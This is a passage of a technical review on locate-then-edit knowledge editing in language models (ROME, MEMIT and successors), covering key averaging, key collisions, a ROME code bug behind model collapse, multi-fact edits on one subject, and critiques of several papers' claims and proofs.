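The twenty prompts are very alike. In one version of the code, the model writes the prefixes by continuing openers such as "The", "Therefore" and "Because", and a full stop separates each continuation from the edit prompt. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) gives "Therefore, I like." and "On this day." as examples, along with one copy that has no prefix. It says the prefix goes before the whole edit prompt, so any words before the name appear in every copy. For "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", every key comes from a name that directly follows "The headquarters of". None comes from another name for the university or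 from a long passage.

### What averaging over prefixes achieves

Averaging removes the part of the key that depends on a particular prefix, and a rough calculation shows how many prefixes this takes. Suppose each whitened key is a fixed vector $\mu$ for the subject plus a deviation that depends on the preceding text. The deviations average zero and have a mean squared length of $\sigma^2$. An average over $N$ prefixes still contains a leftover deviation with a mean squared length of $\sigma^2/N$. This leftover raises the edit key's similarity to itself. It adds nothing, on average, to the edit key's similarity to the key from a new context, which has its own unrelated deviation. The average share delivered in a new context is therefore about

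$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2/N}$$

If the deviations are as long as $\mu$, an edit computed with a key from a single prompt applies at only half strength in new contexts. Averaging the key over 20 prefixes raises this to 95%, and averaging over 60 raises it to 98%.

Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits with two versions of ROME: R-ROME, which uses an averaged key, and p-ROME, which uses a single key from the edit prompt without a prefix. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 95.8% of paraphrases with the averaged key and 88.7% with the single key. The average margin between the two answers was 59.7 points with the averaged key and 46.6 with the single key. In GPT-J, the margins were 70.9 and 63.0.

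On the edit prompt itself, the single key did slightly better than the averaged key, with a margin of 97.7 points against 93.4 in GPT-2 XL. This is as the share formula would suggest, since p-ROME delivers exactly the full edit to the unprefixed prompt, while R-ROME does so only for the averaged key.

In ROME's original tests, sixty short prefixes gave the same overall score as twenty, which is consistent with the calculation above that there was little left to gain. But the calculation assumes that new contexts change the key in the same way as the prefixes do. Sampling more short prefixes can't reveal how the key changes after a 500-token article or when the subject is called by a different name.

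### How much the key changes

Yan and colleagues measured both of these changes at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, using 100 CounterFact facts. They varied the prompts as in their success tests, with reworded names, shuffled names and long unrelated text. They divided each whitened similarity by the subject's similarity to itself, which puts it on the same scale as the share of the edit delivered. Their baseline was randomly chosen keys.

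Rewording the name or shuffling its tokens generally lowered the key similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Long text lowered it less, with similarities ranging from 0.2 to 0.9.

Rewordings probably vary a lot around the typical figure. When Yan and colleagues plotted the keys for Slovenia in two dimensions, some rewordings landed close to the original and others far away. A plot of one subject is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because the key at such an early layer probably still depends heavily on the token where the editor reads it. "Republic of Slovenia" ends in the same token as "Slovenia", while "the Slovenian state" does not.

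The similarities also don't closely track the success rates. They were mostly below 0.4 for both reworded and shuffled names, yet ROME succeeded on 61.0% of prompts with reworded names and 13.0% of those with shuffled ones. Something besides the key must account for much of that gap. The rest of the subject's vector may be one factor. ROME optimises its new value to work together with the other information the model has gathered about Slovenia at that token, and a shuffled name may produce little of that information.

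The measurements may understate how much of an edit reaches a reworded prompt, partly because the paper describes the comparison inconsistently. The figure's caption describes comparing each changed key with the original, but the appendix describes comparing the keys of a subject's rewordings with each other. If the keys of two rewordings each have a similarity of 0.6 to the original and otherwise point in unrelated directions, their similarity to each other is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. So if the appendix is right, similarities below 0.4 are compatible with considerably more of the edit reaching each reworded prompt, which would make the 61% success rate less puzzling.

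The other reason is that neither description mentions averaging the original key over prefixes, as ROME does. By the earlier calculation, a similarity of 0.5 between two single keys corresponds to a share of about 0.95 for a key averaged over 20 prefixes. This relies on the strong assumption that long passages shift the key in the same random way as short ones. But a share close to 1 would fit the 89.8% success rate after long text better than a share of 0.5. Averaging over prefixes can't raise the share for reworded names in the same way, because the average includes only the original name.

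### Unrelated texts with similar keys

A key can also be too close to the edit key. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for positions whose keys lay near those of CounterFact subjects, excluding positions where the subject itself appeared, and kept the ten closest for each subject.

The closest match for Michael Jordan came at the name "Kobe" in a passage about career assists. For Emmitt Smith, an American football player, it came in a list of baseball pitchers, and for the BMW Z3 it came at the words "Toyota Celica" in a report on a rally. The matches usually have something in common with the subject, as expected if the model gives similar keys to names that appear in similar contexts.

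Many of these whitened similarities exceeded 2,500, far above the level of random keys, and Yan and colleagues conclude that an edit to the subject would inevitably change the output for these texts. That conclusion is too strong because these scores, unlike those for rewordings, are raw and don't show what share of the edit each text would receive. For example, the score for Jordan and the Kobe passage is 3,898.8. The passage would receive 97% of the edit if Jordan's similarity to himself is 4,000, but 10% if it is 40,000.

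The search also picked out the ten best matches from 80 million candidates. Among that many, some will be close even if nearly all are far away, so the result shows that collisions exist but not that they are common. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that most pairs of subjects had a share near zero, but a few did not. The damage on standard tests is small. In Llama-2-7B, ROME left unchanged 96.1% of the related facts that Yan and colleagues tested.

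*Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports a case where a collision caused an error. In Qwen2.5-7B, the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" have a cosine of around 0.5, compared with about 0.04 for two ordinary subjects. After the model was edited to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also credited him or Tesla with the iPhone 11. This happened both with the usual covariance matrix $C$ and with the identity matrix in its place. It is a single example, but it shows that $C$ does not always stop an edit to one name from affecting a similar one.

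The rewordings and collisions suggest that a key's distance from the edit key doesn't reliably reflect similarity in meaning. Some names for the edited subject produce keys no closer to the edit key than random ones, while some texts about other subjects produce much closer keys. In those cases, enlarging the value change can't help, as the Croatia example showed.

### Why raw cosines look so much better

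*Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports keys that seem far more stable. It used 200 samples from S2RKE, a benchmark with several facts about each subject, and worded each fact in three ways. For Apple's chief executive, these would be a statement to complete ("The CEO of Apple is"), a question ("Who is the CEO of Apple?"), and the same question after an instruction to answer without explanation. The average cosine similarity between a subject's keys across the three wordings was 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and above 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between different subjects, it was close to zero in Qwen and about 0.11 in Llama.

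These results don't contradict the ones from Llama-2, because the two studies changed different things and measured them differently.

| Change to the prompt | Subject's own tokens | Raw cosine | Normalised whitened similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or instruction instead of statement | Same | 0.84 to 0.92 | Not reported |
| 512 tokens of unrelated text | Same | Not reported | 0.2 to 0.9 |
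| Reworded name | Usually different | Not reported | Mostly below 0.4 |
| Shuffled name | Same tokens, new order | Not reported | Mostly below 0.4 |

The name "Apple" is the same in all three forms. Only the words before it can affect its key, and these are a few words in the question and a sentence or two in the instruction. The high cosines show that a name keeps roughly the same key in different kinds of sentence, but we can't infer from them whether "Apple Inc." or "the maker of the iPhone" would have a similar key. The fair comparison is with long text, where the name also stays the same and the whitened similarity sometimes remained as high as 0.9.

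The measures also differ. A reworded prompt's key can have a high cosine similarity to the original key and still receive only a small share of the edit, because the edit formula weights some directions in the key far more than others.

A cosine of 0.9 between two keys of equal length still leaves a difference about 45% as long as either key. That is not minimal, although *Beyond the Covariance Trap* describes it that way and concludes that the model finds the right key, so the fault must lie in how the inverse covariance amplifies the remaining difference. Whether the amplified difference does any harm depends on the tolerance radius, which is how far the edited value can change before the model loses the new answer.

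Computing both measures on the same prompts would help explain the lost similarity. If reworded names also had raw cosines around 0.9, the weighting by $C$ would account for most of the loss. If their cosines were closer to the 0.5 in the iPhone example, the model would be producing different keys for different names, and no choice of $C$ could fully correct that. The collisions and the iPhone example make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

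The stability seems to hold in nearby layers. Across layers 7 to 11 of Qwen2.5-7B, a subject's keys under different wordings became slightly less similar with depth but stayed close. The keys of different subjects remained nearly perpendicular, as they were in the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

### When the subject opens the prompt

These measurements are all correlational. A bug in ROME's code came closer to an experiment, because it made some edits depend on a key that was very different from the others.

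In early 2024, researchers noticed that a single ROME edit could occasionally ruin a model, leaving it to repeat one word over and over. Gupta and colleagues ran into this when they made thousands of edits in a row, since one bad edit ended every run. They found nothing in ROME's objective to explain it and turned to the code. Instead of the published formula, the code computed

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_o}$$

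where $k_*$ is the averaged key and $k_o$ is the key from the edit prompt without a prefix. The published formula has $k_*$ in all four places. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of ROME*, found the same discrepancy independently.

With the mixed keys, the unprefixed edit prompt still produces exactly the target value, because the two similarities cancel when the test key is $k_o$. Ordinary tests of that prompt would therefore not reveal a problem. Every other key receives its usual share divided by $\rho(k_o)$, the share the correct formula would give the unprefixed prompt. If $\rho(k_o)$ is 0.8, other prompts receive 25% too much. This is a mild error, and it may explain why correcting it in GPT-J raised the success rate on neighbouring subjects from 75.8% to 80.6%. But if $\rho(k_o)$ is close to zero, the division makes the edit very large.

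Yang and colleagues compared edits that collapsed a model with 1,000 edits that did not, and the denominator was more than 200 times smaller for the edits that caused collapse. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows the highest perplexities after editing among the models these edits produced.

| Model | Average denominator, normal edits | Average denominator, collapses | Perplexity before | Worst after ROME | Worst after correction |
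|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

If the averaged key's similarity to itself in GPT-2 XL is about 9.6 in the collapses too, the code multiplies the edit by 240 for every key other than $k_o$. An unrelated word that should have received 1% of the value change would instead receive 2.4 times the full change, which is easily enough to ruin the model's handling of ordinary text.

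The mixed keys were present in every edit, so they can't explain why only a few edits failed. Yang and colleagues noticed that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapses involved a subject that was a single token at the start of the prompt. Without a prefix, such a subject is the first token of the text, and these models give any first token a very unusual key. When Yang and colleagues plotted keys in two dimensions, the first tokens of ordinary prompts fell in the same separate region as the subjects that caused collapses. Adding random text in front of those subjects moved their keys back among the normal ones. Such plots can distort distances, but the tiny denominators confirm that the unprefixed keys had almost no whitened similarity to the averaged ones.

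They suggest that the first token is unusual because it can attend only to itself. As evidence, they found no such difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can attend in both directions. But T5 differs from the GPT models in other ways, so their explanation is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

Llama-2 normally avoids the problem because its tokeniser puts a special marker at the start of every text, so a subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, Llama-2 collapsed on the same edits as GPT-2 XL. The marker probably explains why ROME and R-ROME scored almost the same in Yan and colleagues' tests on Llama-2. Even with the marker, Llama-2 collapses on 21 edits in all of CounterFact, but these follow a different pattern that Yang and colleagues could not identify.

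The position of the subject may also explain why Gupta and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, found these collapses with CounterFact but not with zsRE. They listed several differences between the benchmarks as possible causes, including that zsRE's prompts are questions, but did not settle which was responsible. A question usually begins with a word such as "What" or "Which", so the subject rarely comes first.

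The correction, called R-ROME, is to use $k_*$ throughout. Yang and colleagues made the same change under the name C-ROME. The change prevented the collapses in all three models. After 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 97.9% of edit prompts with R-ROME, compared with 62.4% with the original code.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, checked the diagnosis on three new edits to GPT-2 XL. An edit placing China in Antarctica, computed with the prompt "China is located on the continent of", raised the model's perplexity fiftyfold, and the denominator was about a thousand times smaller than normal. An edit with "Sri Lanka" at the start of the prompt did no such damage, because the subject's last token has another token before it. An edit to "The capital of Germany is", where the single-token subject comes later, didn't either.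 With R-ROME, the China edit was also normal. We can't tell from three hand-picked edits how often the pattern holds, but the results matched the diagnosis on facts that the earlier studies had not used.

Correcting the code stopped the collapses, but it did not make those edits work. If $k_o$ has almost no similarity to $k_*$, the corrected update has almost no effect on the unprefixed prompt, so the edit should fail there. It should work when text before the subject moves the subject's key back towards the average. Yang and colleagues tested the corrected method on the collapse cases with and without text before the subject.

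| Model | Edit prompt, no prefix | Edit prompt, random prefix | Paraphrases, no prefix | Paraphrases, random prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2% | 100% | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100% | 30.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

In the two GPT models, the same edited weights fail on most edit prompts but succeed on all of them when irrelevant text comes first. The value that ROME computed was therefore good enough, and later layers could use it. The measured denominators suggest that the key is the main cause of the failures, although the prefix also changes the rest of the subject's vector and the later attention, because the subject is no longer the first token. The denominators don't fully explain GPT-J, where 30.6% of the edits worked without a prefix even though the subject should have received almost none of the edit. Part of the edit may have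 been applied at other tokens in the prompt. The prefix did not help Llama-2, whose collapses have some other cause.

The percentages correspond to only 77 edits in GPT-2 XL and 85 in GPT-J, and putting a name at the first token is the most extreme way to change its context. Most prompts will move a key much less. Still, this is the clearest evidence that a change in the key alone can determine whether an edit works.

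This explanation does not fully account for the paraphrase results. The paraphrases use the same name as the edit prompt, and a random prefix should also bring its key back to normal, but adding one raised their success rate by only two or three points in the GPT models. Some paraphrases may already have had other words before the subject, which would explain why they did better than the unprefixed edit prompt in GPT-2 XL. Either way, most paraphrases still failed when the subject was no longer at the start of the prompt. Even among edits that had never caused a collapse, the corrected method in GPT-2 XL succeeded on 96.2% of edit prompts but only 41.9% of paraphrases.

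## When does a small change in the key cause a large change in the output?

If a footballer changes both club and nationality, an editor has to update two facts about one person. Locate-then-edit methods do this badly because they read both keys at the last token of the player's name. The keys are therefore nearly identical, but the two facts need different values, and a matrix returns only one output for a given input.

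For $n$ facts that have exactly the same key $k$ and gaps $r_1,\dots,r_n$, MEMIT's formula in a single layer gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{nq}{1+nq}\cdot\frac{r_1+\dots+r_n}{n}$$

Here $q$ is again the whitened similarity of $k$ to itself. When $nq$ is large, the first fraction is close to 1 and the edit adds the average of the $n$ value changes. With two facts, each prompt receives half of its own change and half of the other's. In the earlier Slovenia calculation, half of the change was only enough for a tie.

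ROME makes its edits one after another, so a second edit to the same subject replaces the output that the first one installed. The loss for the second value has no term that preserves the first new answer.

Different text before the name can make the keys differ slightly. The matrix can then return both values in principle, but only by reacting very strongly to the small difference. If both edits are exact, subtracting one from the other gives

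$$\Delta(k_1-k_2) = r_1-r_2$$

Suppose the two keys differ by a tenth of their length, and the two value changes are perpendicular and equally long. Per unit of length, the update must then change the output about 14 times as much along the difference between the keys as along the keys themselves. A new prompt that moves the key even slightly in that direction will change the output a lot. MEMIT's softer constraint reduces this sensitivity by letting the update miss both target values.

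### Editing one subject several times

CounterFact has only 1.1 records per subject on average, so it could hardly reveal the problem. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built S2RKE, a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with at least three facts each and 4.9 on average. They ran six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, and compared edits to a single subject with the same number of edits to different subjects.

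ROME, MEMIT and a MEMIT variant called PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods barely changed, but they scored low even when the edits concerned different subjects. Their scores therefore had less room to fall, which weakens the contrast.

Duan and colleagues then checked whether later edits were damaging earlier ones. They made a series of edits in which the last edit had either the same subject as the first or a different one. The first edit's score was much lower when the subject was the same. In GPT-J, the cosine similarity between two keys for the same subject was close to 1, as the explanation requires.

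In a tighter comparison, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025, *MEMIT-Merge*) took 100 facts about people from Wikidata, such as a person's father or doctoral advisor, and made two versions with the same relations and objects. In one, every fact was about John Smith, and in the other, each fact was about a different person. MEMIT edited all 100 facts at once almost perfectly when they were about different people, but when they were all about John Smith, its success rate dropped sharply at just two facts and was below 50% at ten.

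The key also depends on word order. When the name comes first, as in "John Smith's father is", the key is identical for every relation. When the relation comes first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", the keys for different relations were 10.5 apart on average in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with about 26 for different people. Edits succeeded more often as the distance between relations' keys grew. This fits the explanation, although the groups with different distances also differed in their sentences or subjects.

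Dong and colleagues concluded that facts with the same key should also have the same value. Their method, MEMIT-Merge, groups the facts by subject and searches for one vector that produces all the new answers:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_{j} -\log P_v\big[o_j \mid s, r_j\big]$$

In this formula, $r_j$ is a relation and $o_j$ is its new answer. The approach is reasonable because a subject's vector normally holds many attributes. The table shows success rates on the edit prompts when the batch contains all 100 facts.

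| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, same subject | MEMIT-Merge, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |

The improvement supports the collision explanation, since the main change was to stop requiring different values at one key. But 100 new facts are clearly hard to store in a single vector. The abstract's claim of a success rate above 90% can apply only to smaller batches. Paraphrases did even worse. In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of them succeeded, compared with 86% for different subjects.

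### Tolerance radius and activation deviation

A joint value can also work on the edit prompts and then fail when the form of the prompt changes. On S2RKE, MEMIT-Merge scored 99.2% in Qwen2.5-7B when the prompt was a statement to complete. When the same fact came as a question inside an instruction, the score fell to 75.5%. (The unedited model already scored 26.0% on these instructed queries.)

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* explains this drop by comparing two lengths. The first is the tolerance radius $R$, which measures how much noise can be added to the target value in random directions before the edit stops working reliably. To find it, the researchers ran the original edit prompt and increased the noise for as long as the model still gave the new answer a probability of at least 0.9 in nearly all of ten trials.

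The activation deviation $D$ measures how far the edit's contribution to the output moves when the prompt takes another form:

$$D = \|\Delta W\,\tilde{k} - \Delta W\,k_o\|$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change to the weights, $k_o$ is the key from the edit prompt, and $\tilde{k}$ is the key from the question or instruction. The hypothesis is that an edit generalises only if $D \le R$.

| Average over 200 S2RKE samples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
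|---|---|---|
| $R$, one fact per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| $R$, several facts with a joint value | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| $D$ with the covariance matrix $C$ | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| $D$ with the identity matrix | 17.4 | 2.2 |

For the joint edits, $D$ is slightly larger than $R$ in both models. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* attributes the small $R$ to gradients and the large $D$ to the inverse of $C$.

### Do perpendicular gradients make an edit fragile?

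During the search for a joint value, each relation has its own gradient, the direction that most improves its new answer. In Qwen, the gradients for different relations of one subject had cosines of only about 0.04 to 0.08 with each other. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* argues that each relation restricts the value to its own region, and that these regions overlap very little when the gradients are perpendicular.

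That doesn't follow. Suppose the value has two coordinates, the first new answer wins whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1, and the second wins whenever the second coordinate exceeds 1. The gradients are perpendicular, but at the point (10, 10) both answers survive any noise shorter than 9. The space would be tight if the gradients opposed each other, for example if one answer required the first coordinate to be above 1 and the other required it to be below 2.

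A value change of limited length can't move as far along each of several perpendicular gradients as it could along one alone, and the search penalises long changes. If a change of fixed length is split equally among five perpendicular directions, its component along each is $1/\sqrt5$ of its length, or about 45%. Part of that component has to cancel the old answer's lead before the new answer gains any margin, so the radius could shrink a great deal without any conflict between the facts. The measured drop in $R$ is therefore believable, but the near-zero cosines don't show that the relations conflict.

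### Does the inverse covariance amplify the change?

The earlier two-coordinate example showed that $C^{-1}$ can turn a small difference between keys into a large loss. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* tries to prove that this happens when the form of the prompt changes. It concludes that $D \approx \|C^{-1}\delta\|$, where $\delta = \tilde{k}-k_o$ is the difference between the keys. This would mean that $D$ can be far larger than the length of $\delta$.

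The proof assumes that $K^TC^{-1}\delta \approx 0$, where the columns of $K$ are the edit keys. But the edit's response to $\delta$ is exactly

$$\Delta W\,\delta = G\,\big(I + K^TC^{-1}K\big)^{-1}K^TC^{-1}\delta$$

with the gaps as the columns of $G$. If the assumption holds, the last factor is about zero and so is $D$. The proof reaches its conclusion by leaving out the matrices that multiply $(C+KK^T)^{-1}\delta$ on the left. Those matrices discard everything in $C^{-1}\delta$ except its overlap with the edit keys. Amplification does harm only through that overlap.

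The measurements don't depend on the proof, and they show a smaller $D$ with the identity matrix. How much this matters depends on the length of the whole value change, which we can roughly estimate if the keys from the two prompts are equally long and both updates deliver the full change at the edit key. With the identity matrix, a cosine of 0.9 then means that a tenth of the edit is missing. If that tenth is 17.4 long, the whole change is about 174 long, and a deviation of 26.1 means that 15% is missing. By the earlier arithmetic, losing 15% of an edit instead of 10% would rarely change the answer unless the new answer's lead was very thin.

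*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes a related risk in a method for making many edits in sequence. The method whitens with its own running covariance matrix, not MEMIT's $C$. Early in the sequence this matrix is badly conditioned, so whitening may over-amplify the directions with the least variance. The paper offers this only as a possible reason for weak early results.

### Testing the account with RoSE

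RoSE, the method that comes with the tolerance-radius account, replaces $C$ with the identity matrix to reduce $D$. To increase $R$, it searches for the joint value using gradients averaged over eight wordings of each relation.

| Instructed queries on S2RKE | MEMIT-Merge | RoSE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, edited fact | 75.5% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, edited fact | 75.1% | 87.3% |
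| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | 58.5% | 66.9% |

Removing either change from RoSE lowered its scores, though both reduced versions still did better than MEMIT-Merge. So replacing $C$ seems to help with instructed queries. Averaging over wordings may help for a simpler reason than a wider radius, because the wordings include different linguistic forms and the test uses a different form from the original statements.

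The results also fit the hypothesis less well than the improvement suggests. In Qwen, the identity matrix already brought the average $D$ down to 17.4, below the joint radius of 23.3, yet averaging over wordings still made a considerable difference. In Llama, the identity matrix left $D$ at 2.2, above the radius of 1.7. Full RoSE kept $D$ below $R$ for almost all the measured prompts in Qwen, but 36% of the instructed paraphrases still failed. Individual prompts can violate the condition even when the average satisfies it, but probably not as many as 36% of them.

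A more basic problem is that $R$ and $D$ concern different directions. For a single ROME edit, the vector whose length is $D$ is

$$\Delta W\tilde{k}-\Delta W k_o = \big(\rho(\tilde{k})-\rho(k_o)\big)\,\Delta v$$

When a key receives a smaller share of the value change, the output moves straight back along that change towards the old value. Much the same is true of a joint edit with one value and nearly identical keys. Random noise hardly tests this direction. Qwen2.5-7B's value vectors have 3,584 coordinates, so the component of random noise along any one direction is typically about a sixtieth of the noise's length. For a radius of 23.3, that is only 0.4. Surviving such noise is therefore little evidence that an edit can survive losing 17.4 or 26.1 units of the change that produced the new answer.

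A better test would gradually shrink the value change and record when the new answer stops being the most likely one. It would also need to include the original matrix's output for the new key, because $D$ covers only the edit's change to the weights.

The comparison also implies that isolated edits should generalise easily, because their radius in Qwen is 3.6 times the deviation measured for joint edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* accepts this and suggests that isolated edits overfit, so the model produces the new answer whenever the subject appears. But in the Llama-2-7B tests by Yan and colleagues, isolated MEMIT edits failed on 28% of paraphrases, which shows that a value can work on the edit prompt without working whenever the subject appears. Those tests don't refute the numbers for Qwen, because they used a different model and different changes to the prompt. When a paraphrase changes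 only the words after the name, $D$ is zero, so it can't explain a failure.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports one failure that is hard to explain as a loss of part of the edit. Four facts about Imo State, a state in Nigeria, were edited to place it in Merthyr Tydfil, Wales, with Metz as its capital, a longitude of 17 and a latitude of 48. When asked where Imo State was, the MEMIT-Merge model answered Poland, which is neither the old answer nor the new one. The edited coordinates are close to Bratislava, so the model may have combined several of the edited facts, but this is a guess from one example.

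### Is it safe to drop the covariance matrix?

RoSE can safely use the identity matrix only if the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular. They are on average, but if the keys are equally long, even Llama's average raw cosine of 0.11 means another subject receives 11% of the edit. That may be harmless for one edit but could add up over hundreds.

An average can also hide close pairs, such as the two iPhone models. The keys that Yan and colleagues found to collide after whitening might be further apart in raw cosine, but nobody measured this. Their finding therefore casts doubt on the assumption without disproving it. Hu and colleagues found the nearly perpendicular arrangement of facts in whitened keys rather than raw ones. If raw keys are less clearly separated in the models they studied, $C$ helps separate them.

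An edit also needs to preserve the outputs for ordinary tokens, which $C$ covers along with subjects. Near-zero cosines between names don't show that the outputs for verbs or punctuation will stay the same.

RoSE did little measurable damage in small batches. On instructed queries about unrelated facts, it scored 63.3% in Qwen, compared with 63.8% for MEMIT-Merge and 64.3% for the unedited model. With sequential edits in Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, but those runs don't show whether the missing $C$ was responsible.

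### Large batches and short prefixes

Edits can also interfere with each other when every fact has a different subject. In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to edit 200 CounterFact facts at once, then placed text before the edit prompts. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. For Llama-2-7B, they also compared the ten facts with the lowest "misalignment" to the ten with the highest. Misalignment measures how much the relation between a fact's key and the other facts' keys differs from the relation between its value change and their value changes.

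| Tokens before the prompt | DeepSeek-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2, low misalignment | Llama-2, high misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.50% | 98.50% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 5 | 90.35% | 84.15% | 94% | 46% |
| 10 | 84.25% | 80.35% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 85.10% | 77.40% | 90% | 45% |

The loss at five tokens is surprising because MEMIT computes its keys and values over short prefixes of about this length. In tests by Yan and colleagues, single MEMIT edits in the same model succeeded 92.3% of the time after 512 tokens of text. The two studies used different facts and prefixes, but the gap suggests that editing many facts together makes each edit less robust.

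The misalignment argument starts from the output of a batch update, which mixes the value changes of all the facts:

$$\Delta k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = k_j^T\Big(\sum_\ell k_\ell k_\ell^T\Big)^{-1}k_i$$

Ideally $\beta_{ii}$ is 1 and every other weight is 0. If the keys for facts $i$ and $j$ overlap, the output for fact $i$ may include some of $r_j$. This does little harm if $r_i$ and $r_j$ are similar. Dai and colleagues therefore compare two sets of cosines, those between a fact's key and all the other keys, and those between its value change and all the other value changes. The misalignment score is the KL divergence between the two sets.

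The theorem that is supposed to show that misalignment causes errors gives only a loose upper bound. The bound includes the term $|\beta_{ii}|\,\|r_i\|$. When an edit is perfect, $\beta_{ii}$ is 1, so the bound is at least as large as the entire value change even though the error is zero. The formula for $\beta_{ij}$ also leaves out $C_0$. Llama-2-7B's keys have 11,008 coordinates, so 200 different keys will normally be linearly independent. Without $C_0$, the update (using a pseudoinverse) would then fit all 200 facts exactly, however misaligned they were. In MEMIT, $C_0$ prevents an exact fit, which allows the leaks.

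The difference between low- and high-misalignment facts is better evidence, but each group has only ten facts, and the groups may differ in other ways. The scores also don't predict accuracy well across models. At 1,000 edits, total misalignment was 554 in Llama-2-7B and 562 in DeepSeek-7B, yet accuracy without a prefix was 86.8% in Llama-2-7B and 97.8% in DeepSeek-7B.

EAMET tests this more directly by deliberately reducing misalignment. While searching for each value change, it penalises differences between the cosine similarities of the value changes and those of the keys. If two facts have almost the same key, the penalty pushes them towards almost the same value change, much as MEMIT-Merge does. Among 10,000 simultaneous zsRE edits, EAMET's accuracy stayed stable as the number of facts per subject grew, while the other methods got worse. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026)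 still lists editing several relations of one subject as an open problem, especially in long texts, and suggests optimising the targets of a whole set of edits together.

With 10,000 CounterFact edits and five-token prefixes, the benefit of lower misalignment depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Method | Total misalignment | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 11,506 | 24.95% |
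| Llama-2-7B | PMET | 11,475 | 74.22% |
| Llama-2-7B | EAMET | 377 | 89.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 18,498 | 90.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | EAMET | 374 | 90.49% |

In Llama-2, PMET succeeded three times as often as MEMIT with almost the same misalignment. In Qwen, EAMET cut misalignment by a factor of about 50 but gained less than half a point. Misalignment may contribute to the failures in Llama-2, but high misalignment alone is not enough to make a large batch fail.

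## Is the new value fitted too closely to the edit prompt?

When a paraphrase changes only the words after the subject's name, the key at the name stays the same, so any failure must come from the value or from how later layers process it.

A value that produces "Antarctica" on the edit prompt can still fit that prompt too closely. It can be too narrow, producing "Antarctica" only after the exact words used in the search, or too broad, producing it whenever Slovenia comes up, whatever the question is.

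### What the search leaves free

The search for a target value adjusts one vector (1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL) to make the new answer likely after copies of a single sentence with prefixes added. The loss includes no rewording of the question about Slovenia's continent and no question about its currency.

A small calculation shows why the value is likely to come out too broad. Suppose that moving the value in one direction, $u$, makes "Antarctica" more likely only when the prompt asks for a continent. Moving it in a perpendicular direction, $w$, makes "Antarctica" more likely whatever the prompt asks about Slovenia. One unit of movement raises the new answer's lead on the edit prompt by $g_u$ logits along $u$ and by $g_w$ along $w$. The shortest change that raises the lead by $G$ uses both directions in proportion to $g_u$ and $g_w$, and the movement along $w$ contributes

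$$G\,\frac{g_w^2}{g_u^2+g_w^2}$$

If the two directions are equally effective, this is half of $G$. The edit in the earlier Slovenia example, which needs 6 logits, then also adds 3 logits to "Antarctica" on every other question about Slovenia. On those questions, "Antarctica" overtakes any answer that led it by less than 3 logits.

ROME's KL penalty on the predictions after "Slovenia is a" does little to prevent this because it measures changes in probability. If "Antarctica" has a probability of one in a million there, raising its logit by 3 increases that to about one in 50,000, which adds almost nothing to the penalty. Limiting the length of the change doesn't help either, because the shortest change uses both directions. MEMIT's loss includes such a limit, as *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains.

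### Asking an edited model about something else

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, tested for values that are too broad. Their benchmark, EVOKE, includes questions that involve the edit's subject or relation but have a different answer. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, these could include when Microsoft was founded, who founded Amazon, and which college the founder of Microsoft attended. The last is a multi-hop question, because answering it takes two facts. "Steve Jobs" is the wrong answer to all of them, and the table shows the average probability GPT-J assigned to the new answer.

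| Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, other relation | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% | 37.5% |
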